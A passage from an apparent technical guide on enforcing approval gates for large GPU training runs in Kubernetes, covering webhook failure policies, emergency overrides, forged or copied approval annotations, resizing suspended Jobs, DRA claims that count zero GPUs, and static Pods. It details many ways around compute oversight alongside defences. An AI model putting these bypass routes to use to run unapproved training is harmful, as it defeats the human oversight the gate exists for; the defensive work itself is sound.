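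At 100,000 GPUs, a run would have about a 90% chance of needing a replacement Pod during a single 43-minute outage. A developer training at that scale would need a more reliable check, or one that doesn't cover replacement Pods. It could also keep spare machines ready, as Salpekar and colleagues recommend for faster recovery. If spare Pods are already running on those machines, the training program can use them without a new request, because the API server admitted them before the outage.

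The table overstates the number of collisions because some faults don't require a new Pod. Lablup lists GPU errors that restarting the program can fix, and the kubelet can restart a container without creating a new Pod through the API server. The example Job can't benefit from this because it sets `restartPolicy` to `Never`.

The assumption of independence errs in the other direction, because a power failure or an upgrade can stop a training Pod and the policy engine together. The run then needs a replacement Pod while the check is unavailable. Long outages also do more damage than an average suggests. At Lablup's failure rate, a five-day outage like the streaming company's would have about a four in five chance of coinciding with at least one failure, which could leave the run idle for days.

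### Making it safer to fail closed

The most effective precaution is to limit what the webhook covers. An operator doesn't have to switch all of Gatekeeper's rules to `Fail`. Kubernetes allows one configuration to contain several webhooks with different failure policies, all served by the same engine. Gatekeeper's general webhook could stay on `Ignore`, with a second one for GPU Jobs. Without its address, certificate and other required fields, the second would be:

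```yaml
- name: gpu-approval.example.com
  failurePolicy: Fail
  timeoutSeconds: 3
  rules:
  - apiGroups: ["batch"]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
    resources: ["jobs"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: requests-gpus
    expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.containers.exists(c,
      c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].hasValue())
```

The match condition is true if at least one container has a GPU limit. The question marks prevent the error described earlier, so CPU jobs skip this webhook and run normally even when Gatekeeper is down. The condition must cover every way the cluster allows jobs to request a GPU.

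This webhook would not have caused the Jetstack or staging-cluster incidents, because it doesn't cover ConfigMaps or network objects. Google Cloud warns customers of its managed service about webhooks that cover `kube-system` or objects such as machines and permission checks, but it accepts webhooks that cover Pods in other namespaces.

Even a narrow webhook delays some approved work. Kueue, for example, starts a held Job by updating its `suspend` field, and the API server would refuse that update until the policy engine was working again.

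Running several copies of the engine protects against the loss of one machine. If two copies each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But Gatekeeper warns that copies sharing a physical host, network switch, power supply or rack can fail together. Noble recommends at least two copies in different failure domains, health probes, and a disruption budget, which limits how many copies planned maintenance may stop at once. The streaming company found that the engine also needs a high enough priority to avoid eviction. All copies still share their rules and certificate, so a very slow rule or an expired certificate stops them all.

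Kubernetes also advises operators to exempt the policy engine's own namespace so that a failed engine can restart. This is sensible for Gatekeeper's general webhook. The GPU webhook doesn't need the exemption because Gatekeeper's Pods don't request GPUs, and adding it would let anyone who can create Jobs in that namespace use 512 GPUs without approval.

An operator can move the most important part of the rule into an in-process policy set to `Fail`, so that it doesn't depend on the engine. The API server would then refuse any Job above 64 GPUs that lacks an approval, even if every webhook were down. The engine would handle only what the in-process policy can't do, such as adding up a team's Jobs to detect splitting. If the engine's webhook failed open, someone could split an unapproved run during an outage but couldn't submit it as one large Job.

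### An emergency override

If the engine fails and can't restart, administrators need a way to bypass it. Gatekeeper's emergency procedure is to delete the webhook configuration, which is possible as long as the API server works because webhooks can't block changes to webhook configurations. Some installations include a program that recreates a deleted configuration, so administrators should know how to stop that program first. An organisation that has protected the configuration with a policy on the API server's disk also needs a way to bypass that policy.

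Deleting the configuration turns off the check for everyone. An override for particular people is safer, and Kubernetes provides an example in the form of another match condition:

```yaml
  - name: breakglass
    expression: >-
      !authorizer.group('admissionregistration.k8s.io')
      .resource('validatingwebhookconfigurations')
      .name('gpu-approval.example.com')
      .check('breakglass').allowed()
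```

The condition tests whether the person sending the request has a permission called `breakglass` for this webhook. If they do, the expression is false and the API server skips the webhook. Everyone else still has to pass the check or, if the webhook is down, wait until it is repaired.

For an approval gate, this example exempts too many people. The usual role for cluster administrators grants every action on every object, including `breakglass`, so every administrator could bypass the gate whether or not there was an emergency. A condition that exempts a single emergency account would be narrower. The organisation could divide that account's credentials between two people and set an alert for any audit log entry containing its name. If the check also covers Pods, the override must handle them separately, because the Job controller creates them under its own account.

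An override that works through the API is no use when the API server is unreachable. OpenAI's outage in December 2024 showed this, although no webhook caused it. A new monitoring service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and the overload kept administrators from removing the service. The staging cluster's administrators had the same problem and needed access to the API server's own settings. In a managed cluster, the provider may be the only one with that access, so customers should find out in advance how to get help.

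Unapproved jobs can get through if the API server restarts with its webhooks turned off, as happened on the staging cluster. Administrators could block researchers' requests until the webhooks are back, then run a scan before allowing new work.

### Detecting a failed check

The API server counts the requests that webhooks reject in the metric `apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count`, which includes the webhook's name, the operation and an error type. `no_error` means the engine answered and refused the request, as it should for an unapproved 512-GPU Job. `calling_webhook_error` means the call failed and the API server refused the request under `Fail`. An increase in these errors should alert the people who maintain the engine, because researchers with valid approvals are probably being turned away.

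Under `Ignore`, the metric to monitor is `apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count`. Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric* lists only two labels for it, the webhook's name and type. An increase therefore shows that at least one request skipped the check, but not who sent it or what it contained. To find out, someone has to search the audit log for that period or scan the stored Jobs.

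The API server also keeps a record of webhooks it skipped because of match conditions, according to *package metrics* in the Kubernetes code documentation. This record can't serve by itself as an alarm for the emergency override, because every CPU job that skips the GPU webhook also adds to it.

For in-process policies, Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* describes an audit log entry for requests that break a rule or cause an error under `Fail`. The description doesn't include errors under `Ignore`, so an operator who chose that setting shouldn't expect this entry to show which requests were admitted despite an error.

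All of these counts depend on someone sending a request. If the engine fails when nobody is submitting Jobs, they don't change until the next Job arrives. Kyverno's *Admission Requests Count* describes a counter of allowed and rejected requests, which also doesn't change when Kyverno is down or when nobody is submitting anything. Monitoring can also conceal a failure. At the streaming company, the dashboards kept showing each program's last known state for 30 minutes after the program stopped reporting.

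To avoid this problem, a program could submit an unapproved 512-GPU Job once a minute as a dry run, so that the Job could never start. It would raise an alarm if the API server accepted the Job, or rejected it because of a failed call rather than the GPU rule. After a few months, the organisation could also use the results to replace the assumed 0.1% failure rate with its own.

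## What an approval annotation proves

Anyone who can create a Job can also annotate it, so the annotation `example.com/gpu-approval: "REQ-1482"` proves only that someone added it. A rule that checks only whether the annotation exists will stop a researcher who forgot to ask for approval, but not one who avoids asking by making up a request number such as `REQ-9999`.

Comparing the request number with a list of approved requests catches invented numbers but not ones copied from another Job. If researchers can read each other's Jobs, one of them can copy REQ-1490, approved for a colleague's 1,024-GPU Job, into his own file. To prevent this, the rule can either check that an approver wrote the annotation or look up a record that only approvers can write and that covers this particular Job.

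### Letting only approvers write the annotation

An approver can't annotate a Job that doesn't exist yet, so the researcher first submits the Job suspended. The approver reads the stored Job and adds a second annotation, `example.com/approved-gpus: "512"`. Then she or a queue such as Kueue starts the Job.

The rule relies on the user information in the AdmissionReview, which an in-process policy can also read. With the GPU total calculated as before, the new parts of such a policy would be:

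```yaml
  - name: approved
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/approved-gpus'].orValue('0')
  - name: approvedBefore
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'CREATE' ? '0' :
      oldObject.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/approved-gpus'].orValue('0')
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.approved == variables.approvedBefore ||
      authorizer.requestResource.check('approve-gpus').allowed()
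    message: Only an approver may set or change example.com/approved-gpus.
  - expression: >-
      variables.total <= 64 || object.spec.?suspend.orValue(false) ||
      variables.total <= int(variables.approved)
    messageExpression: >-
      'This job requests ' + string(variables.total) +
      ' GPUs but has approval for ' + variables.approved + '.'
```

The first validation compares the annotation before and after the request. If it has changed, the sender must have the `approve-gpus` permission on that Job. A researcher without this permission fails the check whether they write the annotation into a new Job or copy an approved Job's file. The second validation lets a large Job stay suspended, but allows it to run only if its GPU total is within the approved number.

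The `authorizer` test works as it did in the emergency override. Kubernetes has no built-in action called `approve-gpus`, and it doesn't need one. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the action in such a check need not exist anywhere else. The operator grants it like any other permission:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: gpu-approver
  namespace: research
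rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "patch", "approve-gpus"]
```

Because a Role applies to one namespace, each team can have its own approvers. But as with `breakglass`, every administrator with the usual role also gets this permission and so becomes an approver. The test `'gpu-approvers' in request.userInfo.groups` is narrower, because it checks membership of a group that the organisation's login system can control. An administrator who can impersonate other users can still get past it.

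Neither test stops an approver from approving her own Job. The request to add the annotation contains her username but not the Job creator's, and Kubernetes doesn't store the creator's username in the object. The operator can record it by requiring every new Job to have a `requested-by` annotation that matches the sender's username, and rejecting later changes to that annotation. The approval rule can then require the approver's username to differ from that one. A mutating in-process policy could fill in the creator's username automatically. In *Use of admission policy*, the GOV.UK team kept the option of using something other than Gatekeeper for this and other cases.

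Gatekeeper and Kyverno can both still check the sender's identity in a validation rule, but in Kyverno the check needs a separate policy. *validatingpolicy v1*, a published copy of Kyverno's policy format, states that background scanning is on by default and that the policy writer must turn it off for rules that use the username. If an operator put the identity check and the GPU total in one policy, neither would be scanned.

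### Keeping the approval in a separate object

The second design takes the approval out of the researcher's file altogether. An approver creates a record in the cluster, and the rule looks it up when the Job arrives. The operator could define a new type of object for this:

```yaml
apiVersion: example.com/v1
kind: GpuApproval
metadata:
  name: req-1482
  namespace: gpu-policy
spec:
  jobNamespace: research
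  jobName: large-training-run
  requestedBy: alice
  approvedBy: bob
  maxGpus: 512
```

Kubernetes permissions are set by object type, not by individual annotation. Without any CEL, the operator can therefore let researchers write Jobs and let only approvers write GpuApprovals. A short policy on GpuApprovals can also require `approvedBy` to match the sender's username and to differ from `requestedBy`. For the largest jobs, the rule could require two records from different approvers.

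The record also lets the researcher get approval before she submits the Job, so she doesn't need to suspend it. The record outlasts the Job, which helps anyone who later investigates what ran.

Gatekeeper and Kyverno can look up a GpuApproval like any other record. Gatekeeper's copy may be slightly out of date, so a new approval might not work immediately and a withdrawn one might still work briefly.

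An in-process policy would still need all the approvals in one parameter object. The earlier ConfigMap listed them by request number, which allows borrowing. Listing them by namespace and Job name prevents that:

```yaml
data:
  research.large-training-run: "512"
```

```yaml
  - name: approved
    expression: >-
      params.data[?(object.metadata.namespace + '.' +
      object.metadata.name)].orValue('0')
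```

This rule doesn't read an annotation. A researcher in another namespace can't use the entry, and one in the same namespace can use it only by giving his Job the same name. He could do that after the first Job ends, because Kubernetes lets people reuse names. But Kubernetes gives every new object its own unique identifier (UID), even if the name is reused. If approvers record the UID of a suspended Job, the approval can't pass to a later Job.

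An approver could also sign the Job's details with a private key, and a webhook could verify the signature, so that an administrator without the key couldn't forge an approval.

### Why the person's name is missing from the Pods

Both designs apply to the request to create the Job because a person sends that request. The Job controller sends the 64 Pod requests under its own service account. A rule that allowed only approvers to create GPU Pods would refuse all 64, since the controller is not an approver. Exempting the controller's account would admit any Pod it created, regardless of who submitted the Job.

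A recent security flaw shows the risk of trusting a controller in this way. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reports a "confused deputy" attack, in which a user gets a more powerful program to do something the user is not allowed to do. Someone who could write two types of object in one namespace could make the StatefulSet controller, which manages long-running programs such as databases, create a Pod in another namespace. Kubernetes rated the flaw medium and fixed it in its September releases. Checking only the sender of the Pod request would not have revealed the attack, because the sender was a legitimate controller.

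A better rule traces each Pod back to its Job. In Kubernetes' *KEP-5547*, a design document on scheduling Jobs, each Pod carries an owner reference with the Job's name and UID. A policy engine can use this reference to fetch the Job and check its approval. The rule should also confirm that the request came from the Job controller, because a researcher could create a Pod directly and have it reference a colleague's approved Job. A Job's `managedBy` field, stable since Kubernetes 1.35, can assign the Job to a different controller, so the rule must also recognise that controller's account.

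The person's name can be lost even earlier. A CronJob creates Jobs on a schedule, and its controller sends those requests under its own account, so the `requested-by` annotation on each Job would name the controller. Similarly, if a team submits work through one automated pipeline, every request carries the pipeline's name. Kyverno's *CEL Built-in Variables Reference* shows how a rule can recognise programs by their usernames, which begin with `system:serviceaccount:`. A gate could require Jobs submitted by programs to have an approval record that names the responsible person.

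The Job's own annotations don't reach its Pods either, so an operator who wants the approval to appear on each Pod has to put it in the Pod template as well:

```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    example.com/approved-gpus: "512"      # stays on the Job
spec:
  template:
    metadata:
      annotations:
        example.com/approved-gpus: "512"  # copied to every Pod
```

The rule then has to protect both copies. The policy above covers only the first, so a researcher could write any number into the second. A Pod rule that relied on that number would accept a forgery, which is another reason to look up the Job.

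### Changes after approval

Suppose an approver has allowed the example Job to use 512 GPUs and it is running. The researcher then sends this command:

```text
kubectl patch job large-training-run -n research \
  -p '{"spec":{"parallelism":128,"completions":128}}'
```

The Job now requests min(128, 128) × 8 = 1,024 GPUs. The approval annotation hasn't changed, so a rule that checks only whether it exists, or only who wrote it, allows the update. The gate has to run on updates and compare the new total with the approved number. The policy above does this and returns "This job requests 1024 GPUs but has approval for 512."

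The researcher had to change both fields. The example is an Indexed Job, in which each Pod has its own number. Kubernetes' *KEP-3715* allows `completions` to change in such a Job only if it equals `parallelism` both before and after the change. Raising `parallelism` alone to 128 would have no effect, because there would still be only 64 Pods to complete. Other Jobs can grow through `parallelism` alone. For example, a non-indexed Job with 128 completions and a parallelism of 8 uses 64 GPUs at a time and needs no approval, but raising its parallelism to 128 increases its use to 1,024 GPUs.

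More fields become editable when a Job is suspended. These are the ones that matter for an approval in version 1.37, the current release:

| Field | Running Job | Suspended Job with no active Pods |
|---|---|---|
| The Job's own annotations | Yes | Yes |
| `parallelism` | Yes | Yes |
| `completions` | Indexed Jobs only, with an equal `parallelism` | Indexed Jobs only, with an equal `parallelism` |
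| GPU requests and limits in the Pod template | No | Yes |
| Labels, annotations, node selector and tolerations in the Pod template | No | Yes |
| Image, command and most other template fields | No | No |

Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has allowed changes to a suspended Job's GPU requests by default, so that a queue can shrink the Job to fit the GPUs available. In the Kubernetes example, a queue cuts a training job from 4 GPUs to 2. The same feature lets a job grow. A researcher could submit a suspended Job with 64 Pods requesting one GPU each, which needs no approval, then raise each Pod to 8 GPUs and start the Job at 512. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the person making the change needn't be the Job's creator or a cluster administrator. A rule that checked only new Jobs would miss the increase, but the policy above recalculates the total when someone tries to start the Job.

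A job that has already run can be enlarged in the same way. The researcher suspends it, waits for its Pods to stop, raises the GPU requests and resumes it from the model's last saved state. Template annotations used to be safer because Kubernetes' *KEP-2926* originally let them change only before a Job first started, but a later revision also allowed changes on any suspended Job without active Pods.

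Operators can still turn off changes to GPU requests, but probably not for much longer. *KEP-5440*, the feature's design document, aims to make it stable in version 1.38, scheduled for 16 December 2026, and to remove the option to disable it. An experimental scheduling feature in version 1.36 also kept some Jobs from being resized, as a side effect of rejecting changes to `parallelism`. An approval gate shouldn't depend on that feature, because its current design allows the minimum number of Pods to change so that jobs can grow.

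A check on the total misses some changes. A researcher could edit a suspended Job's node selector to move it from machines with older GPUs to machines with newer ones. The count would still be 512, but the run could do far more computation. The researcher could also extend a Job's time limit by suspending and resuming it, because Kubernetes then restarts the clock for the `activeDeadlineSeconds` field. A Job with a two-week limit that is suspended on day 13 gets another two weeks when it resumes.

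The operator can refuse changes to the template after approval and let only approvers and the queue change `suspend`. Kueue needs an exemption from the template rule if it adjusts where Pods run.

The researcher might also edit the Job while the approver is still reading it. *KEP-5440* warns of a similar problem, in which other programs may act on an old copy of a Job's resources after someone has resized it. Writing 512 into the approval protects the total. To protect everything else, the approver's request can include the Job's `resourceVersion`, a value that changes with every edit. If the value no longer matches, the API server rejects the approval and the approver has to read the Job again.

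An organisation that wants evidence of such edits needs audit logs that record full requests and responses for Jobs, and an earlier copy of the Job for comparison. *KEP-5440* explains that logs containing only request metadata can't show which template fields changed.

### What the approver knew and what runs

With all these checks in place, the organisation can establish that someone using an approver's account allowed a particular Job to use 512 GPUs, but not that the approver understood the run. She may have approved it without reading it, or someone may have stolen her credentials. Even a careful approver can't judge from the manifest whether the model might have a secret loyalty. For that she would need the training code, the data and an explanation of the experiment.

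The approved program may not be the one that runs, either. The researcher can't edit the image name in a stored Job, but the `v2` in the example's `registry.example.com/pretrain:v2` is a tag, which anyone with write access to the registry can usually move to a different image. He could move it between the approval and the start. He could also move it during the run, so that if a machine fails, the replacement Pod downloads a different program from the one the other 63 are running.

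Approvers can avoid this by requiring a digest, a code computed from the image's contents, in place of the tag:

```yaml
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
      c.image.contains('@sha256:'))
    message: Large jobs must identify their image by digest.
```

A digest fixes the files in the image but not what happens after the container starts. Someone with permission to open a command line inside a running container could start another program there. An admission rule can block this, because opening the command line requires a request to the API server. But admission can't inspect files that the program reads from shared storage, so if the approved program loads its dataset and settings from a folder that the researcher can edit, the researcher can train a different model without changing the Job or the image.

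## Which GPU workloads the check misses

An approval check can stop a job only if it examines the job and counts its GPUs correctly. The rules so far cover only Job objects and read only the `nvidia.com/gpu` field. They can miss training programs that run under other kinds of object, request GPUs in a newer way, or start on a machine without a request to the API server. Each gap has a remedy, and regularly comparing GPU use with approvals can find workloads the remedies miss.

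### Kinds of training job

Teams often submit distributed training through objects other than Jobs, such as JobSets. Kubeflow, a set of machine learning tools for Kubernetes, offers the TrainJob, and Ray, a framework for distributed Python programs, offers the RayJob and RayCluster. Their controllers create further objects, which eventually lead to Pods:

| Submitted object | What its controllers create | Where a rule can find the total |
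|---|---|---|
| Job | Pods | Job |
| JobSet | Jobs, then Pods | JobSet |
| TrainJob | a JobSet, Jobs, then Pods | JobSet |
| RayJob | a RayCluster, then Pods | RayCluster |
| Deployment or StatefulSet | Pods | the submitted object |
| DaemonSet | one Pod per matching machine | nowhere, as it depends on the number of machines |
| Pod | nothing | nowhere, if the run uses several Pods |

A rule on Jobs applies to the Jobs that a JobSet creates, but it checks them one at a time. If a JobSet contains eight Jobs of 64 GPUs each, the rule admits all eight, although the researcher submitted a single 512-GPU run. The rule has to cover JobSets too, and multiply the number of Jobs by the GPUs in each. For a RayCluster, which can add workers automatically, it should count the maximum number of workers.

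An operator can easily leave a workload kind off the list that the GPU rule checks. One of Kueue's sample policies covers Jobs and JobSets, and another covers Jobs, Deployments, StatefulSets, DaemonSets and ReplicaSets. Neither covers Ray's objects or plain Pods. The samples serve other purposes, but an operator who copied either list into the GPU rule would leave some training jobs unchecked.

A Pod rule can fill such gaps even though it can't see a job's total. It needs to check only that each GPU Pod comes from a controller whose jobs another rule has already counted:

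```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["pods"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.gpus == 0 || request.userInfo.username in [
      'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller',
      'system:serviceaccount:ray-system:kuberay-operator']
    message: GPU Pods must come from a Job, JobSet or RayCluster.
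```

Here `variables.gpus` is the number of GPUs the Pod requests, and the account names depend on the installation. Jobs, JobSets and TrainJobs all pass through the Job controller, so one entry covers all three. If a team installs a new training tool whose controller isn't on the list, its GPU Pods can't start until the operator writes a rule for it. The operator then learns of the omission from a colleague whose Pods are blocked, which is better than finding an unapproved run weeks later.

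Anyone with the credentials of an account on the list can bypass the Pod rule, so the operator should restrict who can obtain them. The rule also refuses GPU Pods that people create directly. If researchers need such Pods for interactive work, the operator can allow them in a namespace with a small GPU quota.

Clusters that also serve models may need to allow Deployments. A user can change the number of copies in a Deployment through a separate part of the API, `deployments/scale`, and a rule that lists only `deployments` doesn't apply to that change. The operator should list both in the rule.

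### How Dynamic Resource Allocation requests a GPU

The line `nvidia.com/gpu: 8` is an extended resource request, the older way to ask for GPUs, and specifies a resource name and a count. Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) puts the request in a separate object, which can also specify the GPU model or the amount of memory.

Kubernetes' *DRA API Objects* describes four types of object. The hardware vendor's driver publishes ResourceSlices, which list the devices on each machine. A DeviceClass defines a category of devices, such as NVIDIA GPUs. A ResourceClaim asks for devices from a class, and a ResourceClaimTemplate is a pattern from which Kubernetes makes a new claim for each Pod. A template for the example job could be:

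```yaml
apiVersion: resource.k8s.io/v1
kind: ResourceClaimTemplate
metadata:
  name: eight-gpus
  namespace: research
spec:
  spec:
    devices:
      requests:
      - name: gpu
        exactly:
          deviceClassName: gpu.nvidia.com
          count: 8
```

The Pod template in the Job then refers to it by name:

```yaml
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: worker
        image: registry.example.com/pretrain:v2
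        resources:
          claims:
          - name: gpu
      resourceClaims:
      - name: gpu
        resourceClaimTemplateName: eight-gpus
```

When the researcher submits this Job, the Job controller creates 64 Pods, and another controller creates a claim for each Pod, requesting 8 GPUs. The scheduler finds a machine with 8 suitable GPUs free and records the chosen GPUs in the claim. The driver and the kubelet on that machine then make those GPUs available to the container.

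The run uses 512 GPUs, as before, but the Job no longer specifies a GPU count. The approval rule finds no `nvidia.com/gpu` line, calculates 64 × 0 = 0 and admits the Job. The narrow webhook in the discussion of failure policies has the same fault, because its match condition looks for the same line. Without that line, the Job would skip the policy engine.

A researcher who follows current instructions could cause this without meaning to avoid approval. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, published a walkthrough on a small test cluster with NVIDIA GPUs. In it, CNCF turned off the device plugin, the component that normally handles extended resource requests. Every sample program got its GPU through a claim, so the approval rule would have counted zero GPUs for all of them.

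Operators can't avoid the problem by disabling DRA because, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, it has been permanently on since version 1.35. But claims can only obtain devices that a DRA driver has published, so a cluster without such a driver has no GPUs to claim. The rule therefore needs correcting before a driver is installed.

### The bridge for older requests

Many existing jobs use extended resource requests, and their owners may not want to rewrite them. Kubernetes' *KEP-5004* (2025) describes how these jobs can use DRA devices without being changed. An administrator adds a line such as `extendedResourceName: nvidia.com/gpu` to the DeviceClass. When a Pod requests `nvidia.com/gpu: 8`, the scheduler looks for a machine that can supply the GPUs either as ordinary extended resources or through DRA. If it chooses a DRA machine, it creates a claim for the Pod. The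 feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.37.

The bridge helps the approval gate because it keeps the GPU count in the Job, where the rule can check it. The rule therefore doesn't need the claim, which the scheduler creates only after the Pod has passed admission.

But the bridge also adds a second name for the same GPUs. A Pod can request devices from any class by adding the class name to a fixed prefix, as in `deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/gpu.nvidia.com: 8`, even if the administrator has given the class no extended resource name. A rule that checks only `nvidia.com/gpu` would again count zero GPUs, so the rule has to check both names.

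Anyone who can create a DeviceClass can give the GPUs another name. Kubernetes' *Good practices for Dynamic Resource Allocation as a Cluster Admin* recommends that only administrators and drivers have access to DeviceClasses and ResourceSlices. The operator of an approval gate should also update its rule when a new class is added.

### A rule that counts every kind of request

Claims make it harder to count the GPUs a Job uses. *KEP-4381* (2024), Kubernetes' design document for DRA, explains that a Job can refer to a template, which gives each Pod its own devices, or to an existing claim, which all its Pods share. A Job with 64 Pods uses 64 × 8 = 512 GPUs if its template requests 8, but only 8 in total if the Pods share a single claim for 8. In the walkthrough, four Pods shared one GPU through a single claim.

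Some claims don't request a fixed number of devices that a rule can multiply by the number of Pods. A claim can request all matching devices on a machine, or it can list alternatives, such as one large GPU or two small ones. For a list, the rule should count the largest alternative. Kubernetes 1.37 also has an option, off by default, that lets a whole group of Pods share one claim made from a template. Multiplying a shared claim by the number of Pods gives too high a total.

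An in-process policy can't look up a template, so it can't read the GPU count. A policy engine can, but the template might not exist yet when the Job arrives, or somebody might replace it before the Pods start with one of the same name that requests more GPUs.

A simpler approach is for administrators to write a few standard templates and let researchers use them but not create their own. The ConfigMap that holds the approvals can then list the GPUs in each template:

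```yaml
data:
  template.eight-gpus: "8"
  template.one-network-card: "0"
```

The rule looks up each template in this list and adds the result to the ordinary requests:

```yaml
  - name: podSpec
    expression: object.spec.template.spec
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      variables.podSpec.containers +
      variables.podSpec.?initContainers.orValue([])
  - name: requested
    expression: >-
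      variables.containers.map(c,
      int(c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].orValue('0')) +
      int(c.?resources.?limits[
      ?'deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/gpu.nvidia.com'].orValue('0'))).sum()
  - name: claims
    expression: variables.podSpec.?resourceClaims.orValue([])
  - name: claimed
    expression: >-
      variables.claims.map(c, int(params.data[?('template.' +
      c.?resourceClaimTemplateName.orValue(''))].orValue('0'))).sum()
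  - name: gpusPerPod
    expression: variables.requested + variables.claimed
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.claims.all(c, ('template.' +
      c.?resourceClaimTemplateName.orValue('')) in params.data)
    message: Device claims must use a template on the approved list.
```

For the DRA version of the example job, `requested` is 0 and `claimed` is 8, so the total is again 64 × 8 = 512. The validation rejects any Job that uses an unlisted template or refers directly to an existing claim. Since the list identifies templates only by name, `eight-gpus` must request the same number of GPUs in every namespace.

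This version also checks `initContainers`, whereas the earlier rules checked only `containers`. Init containers start before the main ones and can also request GPUs. Some of them, called sidecars, keep running alongside the main program. The Kubernetes documentation gives the introduction of sidecars as an example of a change that can make an established admission rule behave unexpectedly, and recommends testing rules before every upgrade. Adding the GPU requests from both lists can overstate a Pod's use, because an ordinary init container finishes before the main containers start. At worst, someone has to request approval for a job slightly below the threshold.

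The operator has to restrict permission to create both claims and templates. According to the DRA design document, a controller creates claims from templates on the user's behalf, so a researcher without permission to create claims could still obtain GPUs by creating a template. This restriction is stricter than Kubernetes' general guidance, which assumes that people who deploy Pods with claims can use both types of object.

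Kubernetes' *KEP-5018* describes an administrator mode that lets a claim access devices already in use by others, intended for tasks such as monitoring. Kubernetes allows this mode only in namespaces labelled `resource.kubernetes.io/admin-access: "true"`. Operators should keep that label off research namespaces and control who can add it.

A container with full privileges on its machine may be able to use the GPUs without requesting any, and counting GPU requests more accurately would not detect this. NVIDIA uses Kyverno to refuse dangerous privileges. The stated purpose is general security, but refusing them also helps an approval gate.

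### How quotas and Kueue count claims

A ResourceQuota can limit the same GPUs under three names: the extended resource name, the name based on the device class, and a name for claims on that class. The three names used to give different totals. KEP-5004 gives an example with five GPUs in use. One comes from an older device plugin, and pods obtained the other four through DRA, using the extended resource name, the class name, a claim and a claim template.

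| Quota entry | Count before the change | Count after the change |
|---|---|---|
| `requests.example.com/gpu` | 2 | 5 |
| `requests.deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/examplegpu` | 1 | 4 |
| `examplegpu.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices` | 4 | 4 |

Under the new counting method in the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, the earlier quota of `requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 64` also limits claimed GPUs if the bridge is on and the DeviceClass has `nvidia.com/gpu` as its extended resource name. Otherwise the operator has to add an entry for claims, `gpu.nvidia.com.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices: 64`. Other classes need their own entries. The driver in the CNCF walkthrough created three classes, for ordinary GPUs, GPU partitions and GPUs assigned to virtual machines.

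When a claim created from a template would take the namespace over its quota, the API server refuses it. The Pod already exists by then, so it is left waiting for the claim. An operator who sees GPU Pods stuck in this state should check the quota before suspecting the driver.

Kueue has a setting that links each device class to a resource in its queues. According to Kueue's *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, Kueue reads the device count from the template and deducts it from the queue's quota. For requests that use the bridge, it ignores the scheduler's automatic claim to avoid counting the same GPU twice. It doesn't admit workloads that refer directly to an existing claim or use administrator mode, and it normally refuses requests for all the devices on a machine. These refusals suit an approval gate because Kueue holds jobs whose devices it can't count.

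An experimental Kueue setting lets operators exclude certain device classes from quota. It is meant for companion hardware such as network cards. According to Kueue, if a GPU class is added to the list by mistake, its GPUs don't count toward quota. The setting is off by default, and an approval gate doesn't need it.

Kueue normally counts a small GPU partition as one device, the same as a whole GPU. A job on 100 small partitions would then need approval even if it used only about 15 GPUs' worth of hardware. Kueue can instead count the memory each partition uses, if the driver publishes that figure.

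### Jobs that were already running

Admission rules don't stop Jobs that are already running, and the Pod rule above accepts replacements for their failed Pods because the Job controller creates them. An unapproved run that started the day before the rules took effect could therefore continue for weeks.

The remedy is the audit scan that Gatekeeper and Kyverno provide. An organisation that uses only in-process policies needs a separate program to list its large jobs. Either way, the scan has to count GPUs as thoroughly as the admission rule does, because a scan that reads only `nvidia.com/gpu` would miss every job that uses claims.

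It makes sense to run the first scan before turning on enforcement. The operator can then ask the owner of each large job to apply for approval by a set date, and stop the jobs that nobody approves. Later scans will also find jobs that started before a new cluster had its policies.

### Exempt namespaces

The check usually exempts `kube-system` and the policy engine's own namespace, but it can also miss others because of how operators select namespaces. Kueue's sample policies apply only to namespaces that an administrator has labeled, and Red Hat's *Managing jobs and workloads* describes the same arrangement for its version of Kueue. If someone creates a namespace and forgets the label, jobs there go unchecked.

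An approval gate should cover every namespace except those on a short list. The list should identify namespaces by `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, a label that Kubernetes sets to the namespace's name and doesn't let users change, so nobody can exempt a namespace by relabelling it. Kueue uses this label for its default exemptions. If the gate has to depend on another label, a separate policy should allow only administrators to change that label.

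Namespaces exempt from the approval rule still need some protection. A ResourceQuota of zero GPUs works there, and system components rarely need to request a GPU. The operator should also limit who can create Pods in these namespaces, especially the one that contains the GPU driver, because programs there may have full control of the hardware without requesting any GPUs.

### Pods that start without the API server

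The kubelet can start a Pod from a file on its own machine. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) explains that their main use is to run the control plane, since something has to start the API server before it can accept requests. For each static Pod, the kubelet tries to create a copy in the API, called a mirror Pod, so that administrators can see it.

An admission rule can refuse the mirror Pod, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, the static Pod keeps running on the machine. The refusal only makes the work harder to see. Quotas and Kueue can't stop the static Pod either.

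*The Kubernetes kubelet staticPodPath must not enable static pods* (2026), part of the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) security standards for Kubernetes, rates enabling static Pods as a high-severity issue. It requires administrators to remove the `staticPodPath` setting and the equivalent start-up option from worker machines, then restart the kubelet. GPU machines are normally workers, so the requirement covers them. Control-plane machines may still need static Pods, so operators should restrict and monitor access to the static Pod directory on those machines. It also helps if those machines have no GPUs.

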